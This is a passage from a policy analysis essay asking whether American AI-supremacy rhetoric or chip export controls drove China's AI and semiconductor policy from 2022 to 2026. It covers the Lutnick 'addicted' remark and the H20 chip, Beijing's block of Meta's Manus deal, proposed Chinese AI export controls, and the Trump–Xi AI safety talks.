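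- If domestic aims are the main cause, measures should begin before either, and continue when Washington relaxes its controls.

This test is rough because all three causes can operate at once, and the first two often occur together. Sullivan made his remark about a large lead only weeks before the chip controls of October 2022, so Chinese officials had little time to react to the words alone.

American rhetoric may also have helped produce the controls, so even if Beijing reacts only to controls, rhetoric may have influenced it indirectly. Transformer describes how important people in the Biden administration grew more concerned about AGI after the release of ChatGPT. Many in Washington came to believe that AGI would arrive soon and suddenly and give lasting dominance to whoever built it first, and they concluded that America had to stop China from getting there first. This shift can't explain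 the first big round of controls, which came the month before ChatGPT's release.

### Chip policy before the Lutnick affair

Beijing's domestic aims came first. It set up a national investment fund for chipmakers in 2014 and made chips a priority in its Made in China 2025 plan the following year, well before the American controls on AI chips. Although the AI Plus policy's targets date from 2025, Premier Li Qiang announced the policy in March 2024, three months before Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*.

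The controls then made self-reliance more urgent. *Back to the Future*, by the American research firm Rhodium Group, concludes that the Biden administration's change of approach in October 2022 "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance. In 2023 Beijing banned the American memory-chip maker Micron's products from critical infrastructure, according to Reuters. The order of these events and their focus on chips fit the second prediction well.

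Greater effort did not immediately speed up progress. Meyer (2024), in *Nvidia shares fall and its Chinese rivals soar*, reported that Huawei had lost two years redesigning its AI chips so that it could make them in China. In September 2024, Huawei was reportedly still delivering them too slowly for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Controls can make a country race harder while still slowing its progress, which helps explain why supporters and critics often cite the same facts.

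A comparable change is hard to find after the American essays of 2024. That September, after Aschenbrenner and Altman had both published, Chinese regulators did begin discouraging companies from buying Nvidia's H20, the best AI chip that Nvidia could then legally sell them. But *China Urges Local Companies to Stay Away From Nvidia's AI Chips* (Li, Hawkins and Wu, 2024) gave other reasons: regulators wanted to support Chinese chipmakers and to prepare companies for further American restrictions.

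American rhetoric may have contributed to the second reason. The regulators were preparing for controls that did not exist yet, and anyone trying to predict American policy would have paid attention to what influential Americans were asking for. But Washington had already tightened its rules in 2022 and 2023, so the regulators could have expected a third round without reading Aschenbrenner.

### Lutnick's remark and the H20

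The clearest claim that American words changed Chinese policy concerns Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary. The Trump administration blocked sales of the H20 chip to China in April 2025 and reversed itself in July. On 15 July, Lutnick explained the reversal on the business channel CNBC. He said America would not sell China its best, second-best or even third-best chips, but wanted to sell enough that Chinese developers "get addicted to the American technology stack" (Rabello 2025, *Lutnick*, published by Bloomberg the same day). Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips* quotes him at greater length. There he admits that China is "more than capable" of building its own chips and says America should stay one step ahead so that China keeps buying American ones.

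In August the Financial Times reported that senior Chinese officials had found the US trade chief's remark "insulting". According to Fudzilla's retelling of that report, *China turns off Nvidia over loudmouth US trade chief* (2025), the Cyberspace Administration told large companies, including ByteDance and Alibaba, to stop buying H20s on national security grounds. The state planning agency urged companies to avoid all Nvidia chips, and the industry ministry privately reinforced the message. Notebookcheck reported that the Cyberspace Administration acted within a week of the remark.

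According to Tom's Hardware, "addicted" was such a bad choice of word because it recalls the Opium Wars, through which Britain forced China to legalise opium and took Hong Kong. Chinese historians often date the country's century of humiliation from those wars.

Lutnick certainly said it, but the evidence that it changed Chinese policy is weaker than the number of articles suggests, because Engadget, Fudzilla and the others were repeating one newspaper's account, which relied on unnamed people. One of those people, described as close to the regulators, said the speech gave the agencies "one more reason" to push companies towards Chinese chips, so the agencies evidently had other reasons already.

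Regulators were already discouraging H20 purchases ten months before Lutnick spoke. Quartz reports that the planning agency later advised Alibaba and Tencent against Nvidia's less powerful chips, while new energy-efficiency rules also threatened the H20. But officials did not strictly enforce the rules, and Chinese companies ordered more H20s after DeepSeek's success in January 2025.

The American ban in April probably did more than Lutnick to change the companies' minds. During the ban they stepped up their testing of chips from Huawei and another Chinese designer, Cambricon. According to Fudzilla, this led them to reconsider their need for Nvidia, particularly for running finished models, which is less demanding than training new ones. Companies had largely ignored the agencies' policy, but by July there were better Chinese chips to support it.

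Chinese regulators were also worried about the H20's security. In May two American congressmen had introduced a bill requiring advanced chips to carry mechanisms for detecting smuggling. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoor safety risks". Tang (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*, notes that the agency's statement referred to American lawmakers' call for chip tracking. Nvidia denied that anyone could remotely control or disable its chips. Although the bill was only a proposal, it would have given the regulator reason to question Nvidia even if Lutnick had said nothing.

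Bloomberg published its own investigation on 12 August, before the Financial Times report. Its reporters interviewed more than half a dozen people familiar with Beijing's discussions. They named two Chinese motives: fear of tracking and remote shutdown, and the wish to build up domestic chipmakers (republished by Advisor Perspectives, 2025). They quoted Lutnick on a possible trade of chips for rare-earth magnets but did not mention the remark about addiction.

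The close timing is also weaker evidence than it seems. Lutnick spoke as Washington was reopening sales of the H20, so Chinese agencies would have had to decide at about that time what to tell companies about the chip even if he had said nothing.

Beijing's later refusal of Nvidia's better H200 chip followed much the same pattern. Lutnick told a Senate hearing that the Chinese government was "trying to keep their investment focused on their own domestic industry", according to Washington Examiner's *Lutnick says US isn’t sending China ‘best chips’ despite Chinese demand*. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described "a paucity of orders", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Chinese officials may have remembered the insult, but the third explanation fits both cases, since Beijing kept discouraging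 purchases when Washington relaxed its restrictions.

Lutnick's boast probably affected how quickly and how hard the agencies pushed. Fudzilla describes a split in the Chinese government. The commerce and foreign ministries had welcomed Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, because they wanted to look reasonable to foreign businesses during trade talks. The boast would have made their position harder to defend. The account is the best available evidence that American rhetoric can strengthen Chinese hawks, although it comes from one newspaper's unnamed sources.

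Even so, the H20 case is odd evidence for a faster AI race. Biden administration officials had estimated that losing the chip would make it three to six times more expensive for Chinese companies to run advanced models. By discouraging purchases, Beijing accepted higher costs for its AI companies now in exchange for more independence in chips later. Lutnick was also talking about keeping a customer, not threatening to beat China to superintelligence, so the case is little evidence of how Beijing reacts to arguments like Amodei's or Aschenbrenner's.

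### The restrictions of 2026

In 2026 Beijing began trying to keep more of China's AI at home. This greater secrecy changed its approach to the AI race, but an American company's purchase prompted the first of the measures.

In December 2025, Meta announced that it would buy Manus, a start-up that had Chinese founders and had moved to Singapore, for about $2 billion. On 8 January 2026, according to the law firm Withers, China's commerce ministry said it would assess whether the deal complied with Chinese law, including export controls. By April, China's planning agency had told several private technology companies to refuse American investment unless the government approved it. Moonshot was one of them, according to Bloomberg Law's *China to Curb US Investment in Tech Companies After Meta Deal* (2026).

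On 27 April the planning agency blocked Meta's acquisition of Manus in a one-line statement (Crellin, 2026, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*). Dylan Loh, a political scientist in Singapore, thought Beijing wanted to stop talent, data and capital from leaking abroad (quoted in NTU, 2026, *China blocks Meta's acquisition of AI firm Manus*). Zhou (2026), a Beijing lawyer, writes in *The Meta-Manus deal* that this was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover in Chinese AI under investment rules that took effect in 2021. Those rules gave Beijing the legal power it needed three years before the American essays.

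Worry about Anthropic's Mythos model was another trigger for the proposed limits on foreign use of Chinese models. According to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report of 8 July, the commerce ministry had spent the previous month discussing such limits with leading AI companies. Officials also talked about treating leaks or theft of AI technology as national security offences, and about restricting who could fund AI start-ups. Two people familiar with the talks said the authorities were deeply worried that Mythos could exploit weaknesses in software and that Washington might use it against China.

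Fear of Mythos fits none of the three explanations neatly. It is a reaction to an American capability, as in the original theory of the security dilemma. Rhetoric could have made the fear worse, because Mythos belonged to a company that had spent years arguing for American superiority over China. But the people who spoke to Reuters talked about what the model could do and who might use it.

Chinese officials may also have been copying Washington's June order against Anthropic, since their meetings took place around the same time. But Chinese legal experts had already discussed similar limits in May. An official Supreme People's Court journal summarised their proposal, under which basic open-source tools would need only a simple filing, more advanced ones would face a security review, and developers would be either barred from publicly releasing the most sensitive models or allowed to offer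 them only inside China.

On 16 October the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. The proposed controls were milder than the summer's discussions had suggested. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Technology that was already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse of technology such as systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own.

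That reason fits the fear of Mythos and may be sincere. The proposals would also help China in a long contest, since companies could keep selling access abroad while the government watched where the underlying technology went. The dates don't suggest that an American speech prompted the proposals. Amodei had called for tighter restrictions on China five weeks earlier, but the ministry had been discussing its own controls since June or July.

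### Does Beijing exploit the rhetoric?

A more sceptical view is that Beijing uses American rhetoric to justify what it already wants to do. Lennart Heim, an AI researcher at RAND, came close to this view when he told Bloomberg that Beijing seemed to be using "regulatory uncertainty to create a captive market" for as many chips as Huawei could supply, while letting companies meet their remaining needs with H20s. If he is right, the security warnings were partly a way to match demand for Chinese chips to their supply.

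The form of the guidance supports his view. The regulators gave informal instructions, which they could tighten or relax without repealing anything. One person told the Financial Times that this left room for change depending on trade talks and Washington's next moves. An angry government might instead have announced a ban, as Beijing did with Micron in 2023.

American boasts also help Beijing abroad. Lutnick's remark is a nearly ideal quotation for a Chinese diplomat telling African or Asian governments that Washington wants to keep them dependent. Amodei's September 2026 essay is similarly useful because it gave Global Times an American lead to denounce.

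But Beijing can exploit a remark and react to it at the same time. If the planning agency used Lutnick's boast to overcome Alibaba's reluctance to buy Chinese chips, the boast would have changed what Alibaba bought, even though the agency had wanted that result all along. For an American official deciding how to talk about China, it matters whether Beijing would soon have found another excuse. In the H20 case it already had one, since American lawmakers were trying to put tracking mechanisms in the chips.

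Not every Chinese analyst takes American talk of victory as a reason to seek victory too. Sinification's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question* contains a translated argument that Americans tend to think the contest requires absolute victory, while China should aim for approximate parity by keeping pace in the most urgent areas. This is much less ambitious than Di Dongsheng's plan to capture the world's developers. But even to maintain parity, China would have to speed up if America did, and both governments could call their actions defensive.

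A survey experiment could separate the effect of American rhetoric from that of the chip controls better than a timeline can. Researchers could show one group of Chinese respondents a passage from Amodei, a second group a factual account of the controls, and a third group neither. They could then ask all three how much China should spend on AI and whether it should accept safety limits. The results might help explain nationalist pressure on the government, but the respondents would be citizens, students or perhaps engineers, so the experiment wouldn't show how Xi or the planning agency makes decisions.

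### The talks went on

Chinese leaders became more willing to discuss AI risks with Washington in 2026. Xi agreed to a new AI dialogue with Trump in May, and went ahead with their September summit despite the quarrel over Amodei's essay. This suggests that American rhetoric had not pushed Beijing into an all-out race, since its leaders might then have refused such talks.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that at the September summit in Washington, the two governments agreed to create a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications. There were no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the new working groups could help prevent disputes from escalating. According to the White House, the leaders also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Trump seems to have wanted this change more than Xi did,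 since in the Chinese account of their next meeting, Trump used the new term while Xi still referred to artificial intelligence.

Xi went ahead with that meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls again. In Xinhua's account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reports that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without specifically defining it.

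Bessent gave the most detailed description of those guardrails after he returned to Washington. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin "without a human being involved". This covers more than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, which was about nuclear weapons, but it requires very little, since a general who approved a plan written entirely by AI would presumably count as involved. Xinhua's account mentions Xi's general call for human control but no military agreement.

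In the same interview, Bessent said American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He saw no conflict between keeping that lead and the agreement. Trump's position was similar, judging by the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Both governments seem able to compete for a lead and discuss AI safety in the same week.

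The talks count against the idea that supremacy rhetoric makes cooperation impossible. They are weaker evidence that Beijing isn't racing, since rivals in an arms race often negotiate. Washington and Moscow signed arms control treaties during the Cold War while they kept building new missiles. Beijing also had reasons unrelated to AI to meet Trump, such as tariff cuts and a trade truce due to expire in January.

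Nothing China and the United States announced in 2026 required either country to train smaller models, build fewer data centres or let inspectors see what its army was doing. American rhetoric may have made such limits harder for Chinese officials to propose, but Washington did not offer them either. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If either is willing to give up something his country wants to build, that would be better evidence of restraint than another dialogue.
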